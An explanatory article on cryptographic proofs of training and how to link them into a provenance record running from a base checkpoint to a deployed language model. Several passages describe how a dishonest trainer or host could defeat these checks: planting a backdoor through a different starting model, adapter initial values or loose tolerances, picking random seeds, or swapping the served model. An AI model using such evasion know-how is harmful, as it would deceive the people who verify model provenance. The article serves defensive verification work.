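# Linking proofs of training stages into a provenance record from base checkpoint to deployed model

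## How a model is trained in stages, and what a training proof is

A language model in commercial use is usually the last in a series of versions. Its developer trains the first version on a very large body of text and saves it, then trains the saved version further on smaller, more selective data and saves the result. After more rounds of this, the developer compresses the final version and puts it on a server, which is the only part users interact with. The model's provenance is its history, meaning which earlier version it descends from and which operations turned that version into the deployed model.

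Cryptographers have worked out how a developer can prove to an outsider that one round of training ran as declared, while keeping the model and the data secret. Each proof covers only its own round. To document a model's full training history, the developer would have to link the proofs of successive rounds, fill the gaps with weaker evidence such as signed statements, and publish the result as a *lineage record*, which contains everything that describes how the deployed model came from a named starting point. No developer appears to have published a complete lineage record for a production model. Some parts of one exist as research prototypes, and others only as proposals.

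### Weights, updates and checkpoints

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts; the rest of the model is a fixed procedure for combining them with the input. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, presents six open models. The largest has 379 billion weights, stored in a 758-gigabyte file at two bytes per weight.

Training proceeds by small corrections. The training program feeds the model a batch of text and computes a *loss*, a single number that measures how badly the model predicted it. From the loss the program computes the *gradient*: for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. A *gradient update* then moves every weight a little way against its gradient. Take a model with only two weights, (0.50, −1.25). If the gradient is (0.20, −0.40) and the step size, or *learning rate*,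 is 0.1, the update subtracts a tenth of the gradient and leaves (0.48, −1.21). Real training repeats this hundreds of thousands of times with a more elaborate rule, which Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \mathrm{Opt}(\theta_t, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t; x_t, m_t), \eta_t, s_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ updates, $x_t$ for the batch, $m_t$ for a mask that marks which parts of the batch count towards the loss $\mathcal{L}$, $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, and $s_t$ for what the optimizer stores from earlier updates.

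A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. The K2 Team's software wrote one about every 250 updates so engineers could go back to it after a failure, and the team usually kept one in twenty. A lineage record needs only the checkpoints where one kind of training ended and another began.

### What the stages do

*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, counts any identifiable step that substantively changes the model as a stage. For a lineage record, it helps to use a slightly stricter definition, in which a *stage* is one declared operation that turns one or more input checkpoints into an output checkpoint. Averaging two models qualifies, even though it involves no gradients.

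*Pretraining* comes first and uses most of the computing power. Starting from random weights, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in web pages, code, papers and books. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 450,000 updates on 15.1 trillion tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. It usually serves as the *base checkpoint*, where the recorded stages start, but the label can also refer to a later checkpoint. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) uses "Base" for a checkpoint that had already gone through two further rounds of training after pretraining. A record therefore has to identify its base checkpoint by the exact weights.

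*Supervised fine-tuning* continues training on example conversations that show the desired behaviour. The loss is the same as before except for the mask, which now excludes the user's prompt so that only errors on the response count. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as changing the format of the model's responses more than its ability.

In *preference training*, each example contains two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and the updates make the model more likely to produce responses like the better one. People don't have to do the marking. For Instella-MoE, Liu and colleagues used an existing dataset in which the better response always came from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model.

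In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own attempts instead of learning from example answers. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the updates make high-scoring ones more likely. Formally, the stage maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$, the average reward $R$ over text $x$ that the model produces. Much of the training data therefore does not exist until the stage runs, which matters to anyone who wants to prove the stage.

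Each of these stages starts from the weights that the previous one produced, as in the general definition of a training sequence in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). Developers vary both the stages and their order. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, developers who train for reasoning and agent work often skip preference training. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model by reinforcement learning, merged them into one, and did the supervised fine-tuning last.

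The rest of this subject uses a simpler, invented example. A base checkpoint B has two weights, (0.50, −1.25). Supervised fine-tuning turns B into S, preference training turns S into P, and reinforcement learning turns P into R. The developer averages R with a sibling model R′, which another team trained from B, to get M. Rounding each of M's weights to 4 bits gives Q, which is smaller and cheaper to run. The developer then loads Q behind an *endpoint*, the running service that answers users' requests.

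$$B \to S \to P \to R, \qquad (R, R') \to M \to Q \to \text{endpoint}$$

Apart from its size, nothing in the example is unusual. Liu and colleagues released separate checkpoints for the base, supervised, preference and reinforcement stages of Instella-MoE, and averaged three sibling models along the way. The K2 Team published 23 compressed builds of its models, some at 4 bits.

### Hashes, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

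A *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. Changing B's second weight from −1.25 to −1.24 would produce a hash with no visible resemblance to the old one.

A *Merkle tree* extends this to a collection. With four training examples, the developer hashes each one, hashes the results in two pairs, and hashes those two results into a single *root*. To show later that the third example belongs to the collection, the developer reveals it together with the hash of the fourth example and the hash of the first pair. The proof stays short even for large collections. Instella-MoE's supervised stage used about 2.9 million examples, and a membership proof for any one of them would need 22 hashes.

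A *commitment* is a short value that fixes some content before its maker reveals it. It should be binding and hiding, two properties that *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states for the kind of commitment its system uses. *Binding* means that the maker cannot later open the same commitment to different content, so a developer who has committed to (0.50, −1.25) cannot afterwards present (0.48, −1.21). *Hiding* means that the commitment reveals nothing about the content, so someone who holds only the commitment to B cannot work out either weight. A hash alone is binding but may not be hiding, because with two weights of two decimals each, an outsider could hash every plausible pair until one matched. The usual remedy is to add a secret random string, a *salt*, before hashing. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing fine-tuning services, does this with a 256-bit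 salt for the record of every training step.

When the content is a set of weights, the value is a *weight commitment*. It fixes the weights but doesn't show where they came from. To prove their origin, the developer needs a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true while keeping the evidence secret. Suppose the developer has committed to B's weights and states that they add up to −0.75. This example illustrates the four properties that matter.

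- *Completeness*: since the sum really is −0.75, an honest developer can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts.
- *Soundness*: had the committed weights added up to anything else, a cheating developer with realistic computing power would have only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns that the sum is −0.75 and nothing more about either weight.
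- *Succinctness*: for a model with 379 billion weights, checking the proof would take far less work than adding them up.

Succinctness and zero knowledge are easy to mix up. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, complain that people in the cryptocurrency business often say "zero-knowledge" when they mean "succinct". The difference matters for lineage because if the developer publishes all the checkpoints, there is no need for secrecy, but a customer without a data centre still needs proofs that take little computation to check.

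### What a proof of training states

The notion of a zero-knowledge proof of training comes from Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, a 2023 paper whose working system handled logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model than a language model. In words, the prover shows that a committed model is the result of running a declared training algorithm on a committed dataset. In symbols, let $C$ be the public algorithm, so that

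$$\text{model} = C(\text{data}, \text{rand}),$$

where *rand* is the randomness that decides such things as the order of the examples. The trainer publishes a commitment $\sigma$ to the data and randomness, a commitment $\sigma'$ to the model, and a proof $\pi$. The verifier runs a check on $(\sigma, \sigma', \pi)$ and accepts or rejects. Soundness now means that a trainer who commits to any model other than the one $C$ would have produced from those inputs has only a negligible chance of acceptance. Randomness needs care, because a trainer who is free to choose it could choose it maliciously; Garg and colleagues point out that the verifier can supply it instead.

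This is a claim about how the model was produced, but other work under a similar name proves something else. Despite its title, Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT system leaves the training run out of the proof. The trainer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then picks test sequences, and the trainer proves what loss the checkpoint attains on them. That can establish how well S performs, but not that S came from B. Below, a *training proof* always means a proof in Garg and colleagues' sense, and a *stage proof* means one that covers exactly one stage, whether training or another operation such as merging or rounding.

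Ideally, one training proof would run from random weights to R. The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computation this would take. For every update, the prover must cover a forward pass through the model, a backward pass to get the gradient and an optimizer step, so the work grows with the length of the run. Proving is slow even for *low-rank fine-tuning*, which trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the proving time for this method at two to four minutes per update for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the update itself. At that rate, proving 450,000 updates one after another would take about 1.7 to 3.4 years. This estimate is too low for pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model, because each update ran over 33.5 million tokens and changed all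 the weights.

Stages after pretraining can be far shorter. The batch sizes that Liu and colleagues report suggest that Instella-MoE's pretraining took roughly 423,000 updates and its preference training about 440. Some later stages are still long, such as the K2 Team's supervised stage, which used 330 billion tokens and ran for more than eight days. Even so, a developer with a limited budget for proofs will generally get the most from it by spending it on stages after pretraining.

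A second reason, which would remain even if proofs took less compute, is that the company that fine-tunes a model is often not the one that pretrained it. It has the base weights, perhaps from a public download, but not the pretraining data or a record of the run, so it can prove only its own part of the training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this situation, designed to prove that a released model came from a public starting checkpoint under a declared program and committed data.

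Garg and colleagues' formula has no separate input for starting weights, which works for a run that begins from random weights. When a fine-tuning stage is proved separately, its starting weights must be an input, so its algorithm is better written as $C(\text{start}, \text{data}, \text{rand})$. Suppose the developer in the example holds two valid proofs, one for a supervised stage that ended in S and one for a preference stage that ended in P. The second proof guarantees only that the declared method produced P from *some* starting weights. If nothing ties those weights to S, the developer could have started from a different model, say one with a hidden backdoor, and both proofs would still pass. To rule this out, the developer needs a *linking proof*, which shows that the weights used inside a stage proof are the ones that an outside commitment fixes. Linking each stage to the next joins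 the stage proofs into a chain, which a further technique, the recursive proof, can shrink to a single proof.

### Who wants the record, and who might cheat

A customer who pays someone else to fine-tune a model has the most direct interest in a training proof. The customer gets back a file and perhaps a graph of falling loss, and neither shows that the provider did the agreed work. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia and colleagues list seven ways a provider might cheat. It could skip updates, save computing power with smaller batches or a cheaper base model, forge the files it hands over, tamper with individual updates (to plant a backdoor, for instance), manipulate the randomness, depart from the agreed settings or data, or rewrite the training history afterwards. Most of these save money, so they are tempting even to a provider that doesn't want to harm the customer.

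Downstream developers worry instead about inheriting whatever is in the model they build on. American and Chinese labs now build on each other's models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. A firm that buys such a product may care about the original model's licence or known flaws, but the seller may prefer not to name that model.

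Auditors and regulators become involved when a developer has made a promise about how it trained a model. Garg and colleagues give the example of a company accused of neglecting fairness measures in its loan-approval model. A training proof would let the company answer the charge without handing over its customers' data. The developer may also need to keep the model's weights secret from the auditor. Liang and colleagues assume an auditor who follows the procedure honestly but tries to extract the weights from whatever the trainer sends. Sometimes the developer wants the record most. A company accused of stealing its model, or of copying a rival's model by training on its outputs, could use a training proof to show that it did the work itself.

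The last party with an opportunity to cheat is the host of the endpoint, which may not be the developer. A host can save money by serving a smaller or more coarsely rounded model than the one it advertises, or it can pass requests on to another company's model. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, September 2026) relayed a report that China's internet regulator was investigating whether the AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had sent their users' prompts to Claude, the model of their American competitor Anthropic. The allegation was unproven. If the host of the example model made such a substitution, users would get answers from a different model even if every proof from B to Q were valid.

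## What a proof of one stage must state to serve as a link

A verifier who accepts a proof learns only that its exact statement is true. Whether a proof can join B to S, or S to P, therefore depends on what its statement mentions. Researchers have built several systems called "proof of training" or something similar, but many of the statements these systems prove leave out the starting weights, the procedure or both.

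### The stage statement

Take the supervised stage of the example, which turns B into S, and shrink it to a single update so that the numbers stay visible. Suppose the training data give the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \tfrac12\left[(w_1-0.30)^2+(w_2+0.85)^2\right].$$

At a learning rate of 0.1, this loss produces the same update as the earlier two-weight example, from B = (0.50, −1.25) to S = (0.48, −1.21). The developer wants to prove this to someone who may see the learning rate but not the weights or the data.

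The developer publishes the procedure $C$ and three commitments: $\sigma_{\text{start}}$ to the starting weights, $\sigma_{\text{end}}$ to the ending weights and $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ to the dataset. The weights, the batches and everything the run computes along the way stay private. The statement is that the developer knows weights $W_{\text{start}}$ and $W_{\text{end}}$, a dataset $D$ and randomness *rand* such that

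- the three commitments open to $W_{\text{start}}$, $W_{\text{end}}$ and $D$, and
- $W_{\text{end}} = C(W_{\text{start}}, D, \text{rand})$.

A link needs a *proof of knowledge*, which shows that the prover knows suitable weights. A proof only that such weights exist would establish almost nothing. A commitment is far shorter than the file it fixes, so many different sets of weights fit the same commitment, even though nobody can find two of them.

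The procedure $C$ has to be public and complete. If $C$ were secret, every pair of checkpoints would satisfy the statement, because some program always turns the first into the second (for instance, one that ignores its input and writes out the second). Omitting even one setting can let a false claim pass. If $C$ specifies one gradient update but leaves the learning rate to the developer, the developer can reverse the order and claim that B came from S. The gradient at S is (0.18, −0.36), and a learning rate of −1/9 leads exactly back to (0.50, −1.25), so the proof passes. With the rate fixed at 0.1, an update from S leads to (0.462, −1.174), and the reversed claim fails. If $C$ omits the number of updates, a provider can perform none, present the unchanged model as fine-tuned, and truthfully prove that it followed the procedure.

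A developer who can pick the dataset afterwards could also choose one whose loss has its minimum at (0.68, −1.61), so that a single update at the proper learning rate carries S to B. The proof would be valid and its statement true, because $C$ does turn S into B on those data, but it wouldn't show that B existed first, because a stage proof contains no dates. Akgül and colleagues suggest recording the dataset commitment, the hash of the starting weights and the hash of the procedure in a public registry before training starts. If B was already public by the date of the entry, the verifier can reject the claim that B came from S. Finding such a dataset is much harder for billions of weights than for two, but dated commitments are easy enough to make that a record shouldn't rely on that difficulty.

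### Proofs of the path

A direct proof of the stage statement covers every update between the two checkpoints. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains pairs of thin matrices and adds the product of each pair to an original weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 pair has about 65,500 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The proof must still cover the forward and backward passes through the whole model.

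VeriLoRA proves the matrix products with a protocol called *sumcheck*. Suppose the model multiplies B's weights, scaled by 100 to make them whole numbers, by the input (2, 1). The result is 50·2 − 125·1 = −25. The prover draws a line through the two weights, $w(X) = 50 - 175X$, which equals 50 at $X=0$ and −125 at $X=1$, and another through the inputs, $x(X) = 2 - X$. It sends the verifier their product, $100 - 400X + 175X^2$. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 sum to −25. It then picks a random number, say 3, and checks that the polynomial's value there, 475, equals $w(3)\cdot x(3) = (-475)(-1)$. A prover who claimed −24 would have to send a different polynomial, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. Since the verifier picks from about $2^{254}$ numbers, the false polynomial has practically no chance of passing.

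The verifier needs only one number derived from the weights, $w(3)$, and the prover must show that this number agrees with the weight commitment, which ties the arithmetic to one particular checkpoint. A table with $2^n$ entries takes $n$ rounds. For functions that don't reduce to additions and multiplications, such as the softmax in attention, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. Liao and colleagues use tables of 65,536 entries and split every softmax input into five digits so that each digit fits into a table.

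In their tests, which trained the thin matrices of one type of attention weight, proving took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, on a single data-centre GPU. Verification took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds, and committing to the weights took another 156 to 554 seconds. The two to four minutes per update quoted earlier match these proving times, which are for a batch of one example. Nearly all the proving time goes into the forward and backward passes, so it should grow roughly in proportion to batch size. At that rate, proving a modest stage of 1,000 updates with 64 examples each would take 90 to 185 days on one GPU. More GPUs would shorten this time but not reduce the total computation. This is still a large advance on Kaizen, an earlier path proof, which needed about 15 minutes per update for an image classifier with 10 million weights, according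 to Liang and colleagues.

VeriLoRA keeps the starting weights private, which suits the middle stages of a lineage, where a developer may not want to release S. For the proof to serve as a link, though, the procedure should require that the product of the thin matrices starts at zero. Ordinary low-rank fine-tuning does this by setting one of the two matrices to zero, so that the model starts out identical to the original. Liao and colleagues treat the matrices' initial values as a committed input. A prover who could choose both freely might hide a backdoor in their product, run one honest update with a tiny learning rate, and obtain a valid proof.

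Verifiable Fine-Tuning, by Akgül and colleagues, comes closest to the full stage statement. Its public inputs are a hash of the starting weights, a commitment to the dataset and a description of the training procedure, which includes the loss, optimizer, learning-rate schedule, number of batches and rule for the random seed. The private inputs are the batches, the activations and the optimizer's stored values. The trainer proves each update separately, including that its batch came from the committed dataset, and then folds the proofs into one. The proof failed when Akgül and colleagues tampered with the learning rate or an optimizer setting.

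Akgül and colleagues' headline figures mix per-update and per-run measurements. Proving takes 16.8 seconds per update (31.2 at rank 16), while the 181 milliseconds of verification and the 4.1-megabyte proof are for a whole run. Folding 10,000 update proofs took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs, but generating those proofs first takes about 47 hours at 16.8 seconds each. Even this looks very fast beside VeriLoRA, since the default batch is 64 examples rather than one. But Akgül and colleagues name neither the base model nor its size, so the two systems' performance can't be compared, and Liao and colleagues' figures are the safer basis for a budget.

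Three details of the design would need to change, or at least become more precise, before its proofs could form a chain:

- **The starting hash.** The design assumes public starting weights and publishes a plain hash of them. That works if B is a free download, but a secret S needs a salted commitment.
- **The ending hash.** Akgül and colleagues define a checkpoint's hash in two ways, once as a hash of the weights and once as a running hash that also absorbs the update, the learning rate and details of the batch. The next stage starts from weights, so it needs a commitment to the weights alone.
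- **The tolerance.** The verifier accepts each new value if it lies close enough to the exact result. By the paper's formula, the permitted error is the error budget for the softmax, 0.003 by default, plus the rounding error.

The tolerance is the most serious of these. Taken literally, the formula would let a trainer move a weight by 30 over 10,000 updates by always erring in the same direction. Most weights in a language model are well below 1. Akgül and colleagues report that attempts to exploit the tolerances failed, but they describe a different attack, which pushes values towards the edge of the permitted range. A stage statement can avoid the problem by defining $C$ in fixed-point arithmetic, including every rounding, so that only one output is correct.

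Path proofs also don't stop a trainer from running the procedure honestly with many random seeds and keeping the model it likes best, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025). They trained a reference model and then 1,000 more with different seeds, and found that a cheating trainer could flip up to 13.4% of the confident predictions this way. Having the verifier supply the seed, the remedy mentioned earlier, would force the trainer to repeat the training for every new verifier. Deriving the seed from the data commitment doesn't solve the problem, because the trainer can keep changing the commitment's salt until it gets a convenient seed.

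The link still holds despite this objection, because S descends from B by the declared procedure whichever seed the trainer used. But the objection weakens any conclusion about how S behaves. For a record that strangers will check, it seems best to draw the seed from a public source of randomness after the trainer has committed to the starting weights and the data, though Tan and colleagues object that this adds an outside party to trust.

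### Cheaper proofs that skip the path

Tan and colleagues' own answer is to prove something about the finished model instead. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, it has a lowest point, and the prover can show that the model lies near it. Let $w^*$ be the weights at the lowest point. The prover doesn't need to find $w^*$, because the gradient there is zero and the gradient elsewhere limits how far away it can be. Training often adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to discourage large weights, and with this penalty

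$$\lVert w - w^*\rVert \le \frac{\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(w)\rVert}{\lambda}.$$

One gradient calculation on the final model thus replaces the whole history of updates. In tests on logistic regression and support vector machines, two simple kinds of classifier, this made the computation to be proved up to 246 times smaller than with a path proof. Because the statement no longer includes the seed, the attack based on the seed no longer applies.

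The proof also doesn't identify the starting weights. In the example, the lowest point is (0.30, −0.85), and repeated updates lead there from B or from an unrelated model U = (3.00, 2.00), so a proof that the result lies within 0.01 of that point would be the same for both. This hardly matters for a loan-scoring model, because the data determine the best model and nobody needs to know where training began. When a language model is fine-tuned, however, the loss isn't convex in the weights, and most of the result's value comes from the starting checkpoint. Tan and colleagues note that researchers have found convex formulations for some neural networks, including transformers with regularized training, but didn't test their method on any of them.

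Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT does work on language models. It proves a committed checkpoint's loss on text that the auditor picks after the commitment, so the trainer cannot tune the model to that text. The auditor sets an acceptable range for the loss before the trainer commits. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and verification took less than half a second. These figures add up separate timings of the main operations, run on synthetic numbers and a sequence of 512 tokens, so a complete proof could take longer. But the trainer needs only one proof per audit, however many updates the stage contained.

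In one version of this statement, the trainer also commits to a reference checkpoint and proves that the new model does better than the reference on the auditor's text. If the reference is B, the statement includes commitments to both B and S, as a link would. But it doesn't prove that S descends from B, because a better model from a rival company would also pass. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a guarantee of provenance. The certificate does provide evidence about results, which a path proof lacks, since a developer can carry out a training procedure perfectly and end up with a worse model.

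Other proofs limit how far two checkpoints differ. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, start from commitments to both sets of weights and prove that the difference between them is small in overall size, has low rank, or affects only a few weights. For a transformer with 7 billion weights, proving took 8.2 minutes, verification took 310 milliseconds, and the proof was 3.8 megabytes, again regardless of how many updates the stage contained. A customer could use such a proof to check that a provider changed only what the contract allowed. The size test is looser than Shang and Chen report. They say it almost always rejects a change 10% over the limit, but by the bound they cite, such a change would almost always pass. This is because the test adds up the changes with random signs and rejects only if a total exceeds a threshold, which at their stated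 confidence is more than six times the limit. Shang and Chen also stress that a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) instead addresses whether an answer came from a model trained on an approved dataset. A hospital might want to know that a reply about its cancer patients came from a model trained on its own records. The system ties the answer to a committed model, and the model to a dataset that an authority has signed. It does not prove the training steps, which keeps proof times under a second. The paper describes this as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the data. The guarantee concerns only the data, so the model could have started from any checkpoint.

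### Testing the proofs on false claims

In the example, the developer makes one true claim, that S came from B, and two false claims, that B came from S and that S came from the unrelated model U. The end-point proof requires a distance of at most 0.5 from the lowest point, and the difference proof allows a change of at most 0.05 in overall size.

| What the developer proves | S came from B (true) | B came from S (false) | S came from U (false) |
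|---|---|---|---|
| Path: the declared update turns the first model into the second | passes | fails | fails |
| End point: the second model lies near the lowest point | passes | passes | passes |
| Outcome: the second model has a lower loss than the first | passes | fails | passes |
| Difference: the two models lie close together | passes | passes | fails |

The difference proof passes with the ends swapped because the distance from B to S, about 0.045, equals the distance from S to B. The siblings R and R′ cause a similar problem. Both descend from B, so if each is close to B, they are also fairly close to each other. With a slightly larger limit, a developer could present either one as the other's parent.

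Outcome and difference proofs together rule out both false claims in the table, and for a model of around 10 billion weights they would take minutes instead of months. A developer for whom a path proof is impractical could reasonably publish both as evidence that S is a modestly changed and improved version of B. But only the path proof ties S to the declared procedure and data. A developer who had trained on forbidden data, or edited a few weights by hand to plant a backdoor, could still produce the other two, provided the changes stayed within the limit and the loss still fell.

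## Commitments that tie two proofs to the same weights

The proof of the supervised stage contains a commitment $\sigma_{\text{end}}$ to S, and the proof of the preference stage contains a commitment $\sigma_{\text{start}}$ to whatever weights that stage started from. In the simplest case, the verifier only has to check that these two short values are equal. This is enough because each proof is a proof of knowledge. If the two stages had used different weights, the developer would know how to open one commitment to two different sets of weights, which binding rules out. This holds even when a different company runs each stage, because the companies could not find a second opening by pooling what they know.

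The commitment values for the same weights match only if both proofs use the same commitment scheme, the same salt and the same way of turning weights into numbers. Otherwise, the developer needs a linking proof. The salt is easy to forget, but a company that receives S as a bare weight file cannot reproduce a salted commitment without it.

### One checkpoint, many encodings

Most proof systems need fixed-point arithmetic, so the developer multiplies each weight by a scale and stores the result as a whole number. Checkpoint B's weights (0.50, −1.25) become (8, −20) at scale 16 and (128, −320) at scale 256. The developer commits to these whole numbers, so two honest developers who use different scales can publish unrelated commitment values for the same checkpoint. In this example, a linking proof only has to show that each number in the second list is 16 times its counterpart in the first.

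The conversion isn't exact for S. Its weights (0.48, −1.21) round to (8, −19) at scale 16 and to (123, −310) at scale 256, but 16 times 8 is 128, not 123. The two sets of rounded weights are slightly different models, so the record needs a declared rounding stage between them instead of a claim that they are equal.

Proof systems can represent even the same whole number differently. They calculate in a *prime field*, which contains the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$ and wraps around at the end, so −20 becomes $p-20$. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving which text a committed language model generated. That system's prime is 2,130,706,433, so −20 becomes 2,130,706,413. VeriLoRA's prime has about 77 digits, so its form of −20 does too.

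A lineage record therefore needs a written encoding rule that settles at least these points:

- **Tensor order.** A file can list the weight matrices alphabetically or in the order in which the model uses them.
- **Shapes.** The rule must give each matrix's dimensions and say whether its numbers run along the rows or down the columns.
- **Padding.** Many proof systems extend a list with zeros until its length is a power of two, which changes its hash. Trailing zeros don't change a polynomial that has the weights as coefficients, but then a model whose last weight is zero has the same commitment as a model without that weight, unless the rule also fixes the length.
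- **Number format and scale.** Floating-point formats have both a 0 and a −0. They are equal as numbers but differ as stored bits, so they hash differently.
- **Shared tensors.** Some language models use one matrix both to read tokens in and to score candidates for the next token. If the encoding stores two copies, the proof must show that they are equal, or a cheating developer could alter one of them.
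- **Adapters.** Doubling one of the two thin matrices from low-rank fine-tuning and halving the other leaves their product unchanged but changes the commitment. It seems best to commit to the base and the adapter separately, so that the base keeps the value its maker published, and to treat adding them together as a stage of its own.

Some systems commit to something other than the checkpoint its developer saved. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a model identifier that also covers hidden prompts and the rule for sampling tokens, so editing a system prompt would change the identifier even if the weights stayed the same. Solberg's commitment is to the integers that a deterministic program computes from the original checkpoint. Among other steps, the program rotates the weight matrices so that rounding does less damage. Anyone can rerun the program on a public checkpoint and compare the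 result. If R is secret, its developer would have to prove the conversion.

### What it costs to recompute a commitment

The most direct linking proof recomputes the commitment inside the stage proof. The developer adds a condition to the statement being proved, that encoding the starting weights by the agreed rule and hashing the result gives the published value. This works with any commitment scheme, but the computation needed depends on how well the scheme's operations fit the proof system's arithmetic.

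SHA-256, a standard hash for files, operates on individual bits, and the proof has to account for each bit separately. Poseidon is a hash made of field additions and multiplications, so it takes less computation to prove, but cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses in it. A Merkle root takes as much computation to prove as the hashes in its tree, but it lets the developer open one block of weights without touching the rest.

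A *polynomial commitment* treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial. At scale 16, B becomes $w(X) = 8 - 20X$. The developer can later prove the polynomial's value at any chosen point without revealing the weights. One such scheme, KZG, produces a very short commitment and allows fast checks, but it needs a *trusted setup*, in which someone generates public parameters from a secret number and must then destroy the number. Anyone who kept it could prove false values. Pedersen commitments need no such secret, but checking an opening takes longer as the model grows.

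Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) compared several of these options in *Artemis*, using proofs that a committed model had produced a particular output. Their six models ranged from a digit classifier with 8,000 weights to a version of GPT-2 with 81 million. Each multiple in the table is the proving time divided by the time for the same proof without a commitment check.

| Commitment | Cost of linking inside a proof | Trusted setup | Opening a part |
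|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 of the file | 18 to 27 times on the two smallest models; out of memory on the others | no | not possible without the whole file |
| Poseidon | 3 to 19 times; out of memory on GPT-2 | no | not possible without the whole input |
| Merkle root | depends on the hash in the tree | no | one block, with a short list of hashes |
| Polynomial commitment, by the Artemis method | 1.02 to 1.14 times | KZG yes, Pedersen no | the value at any point |

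These types can overlap. Solberg's system evaluates the weight polynomial at many points (Reed–Solomon coding) and puts the values in a Merkle tree, whose published root serves as a polynomial commitment.

Hashing would add relatively less work to a training proof than these multiples suggest. Lycklama and colleagues compared hashing the weights once with proving one run of the model. A path proof covers thousands of forward and backward runs but has to hash the weights only at the start and the end. Memory may be the harder limit, since the Poseidon version of the GPT-2 proof needed more than the 4 terabytes on the largest machine available.

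Newer systems can prove hashes much faster. Solberg built a circuit for BLAKE3, a fast general-purpose hash, that takes 2.8 microseconds to prove each compression, the operation that processes 64 bytes of input. At that rate, proving the hash of a model with 13 billion two-byte weights would take about 20 minutes, and the largest K2-Horizon model would take about 10 hours. These estimates leave out the time needed to commit to the hash's intermediate values, so the real times would be longer. Even so, 20 minutes is short compared with a path proof, which can take months for a modest stage. A customer could also check a downloaded model against the record with an ordinary hashing tool. For proofs that take only minutes, such as the difference proofs described earlier, hashing would take up most of the total time, so a faster way to link them would be useful.

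### Checking one random point

The Artemis method avoids recomputing the commitment. It treats the weights inside the proof and the committed weights as two polynomials and checks that they have the same value at a random point. If they do, the weights are almost certainly identical, because two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point. Sumcheck relies on the same fact. Even for models with 13 billion weights, two different polynomials agree at fewer than 13 billion of the field's points.

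Suppose the developer has published a polynomial commitment to B at scale 16 and must show that the supervised stage started from those weights. The steps below use ordinary whole numbers in place of field elements.

1. The developer picks a random number $\mu$, the *mask*, and publishes a commitment to it. Let $\mu = 7$.
2. The developer fixes the numbers inside the stage proof, including the weights and the mask.
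3. Only then does the verifier pick two random numbers, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 3$. If nobody is there to pick them, the developer derives them from a hash of everything published so far.
4. Inside the proof, the developer computes $\rho = \mu + \alpha\, w(\beta)$ from the weights that the stage used, and reveals the result. Here $\rho = 7 + 2(8 - 60) = -97$.
5. Outside the proof, the verifier multiplies the weight commitment by $\alpha$ and adds the commitment to the mask. The scheme must be *homomorphic*, which means that adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents. The verifier therefore now holds a commitment to $7 + 2(8 - 20X) = 23 - 40X$.
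6. The developer proves that this combined polynomial has the value −97 at $X = 3$, which it does.

If the stage had started from (8, −19), step 4 would have given −91, and the developer could not have completed step 6. The order matters because a developer who knew $\beta$ in advance could look for false weights that give the right value at $\beta$.

The mask keeps the weights secret. Without it, the developer would reveal $w(3) = -52$, an equation in the two unknown weights. But the mask also gives the developer a way to cheat, so the method needs $\alpha$. Suppose the formula were just $\mu + w(\beta)$ and the developer had used the false weights (8, −19) in the proof. It could commit to $7 + X$ as the mask outside the proof while using 7 inside. Both calculations would give −42, and the false weights would pass. With $\alpha = 2$, they give −94 and −91. The developer has to fix the mask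 before learning $\alpha$, so it cannot prepare a mask that makes up the difference.

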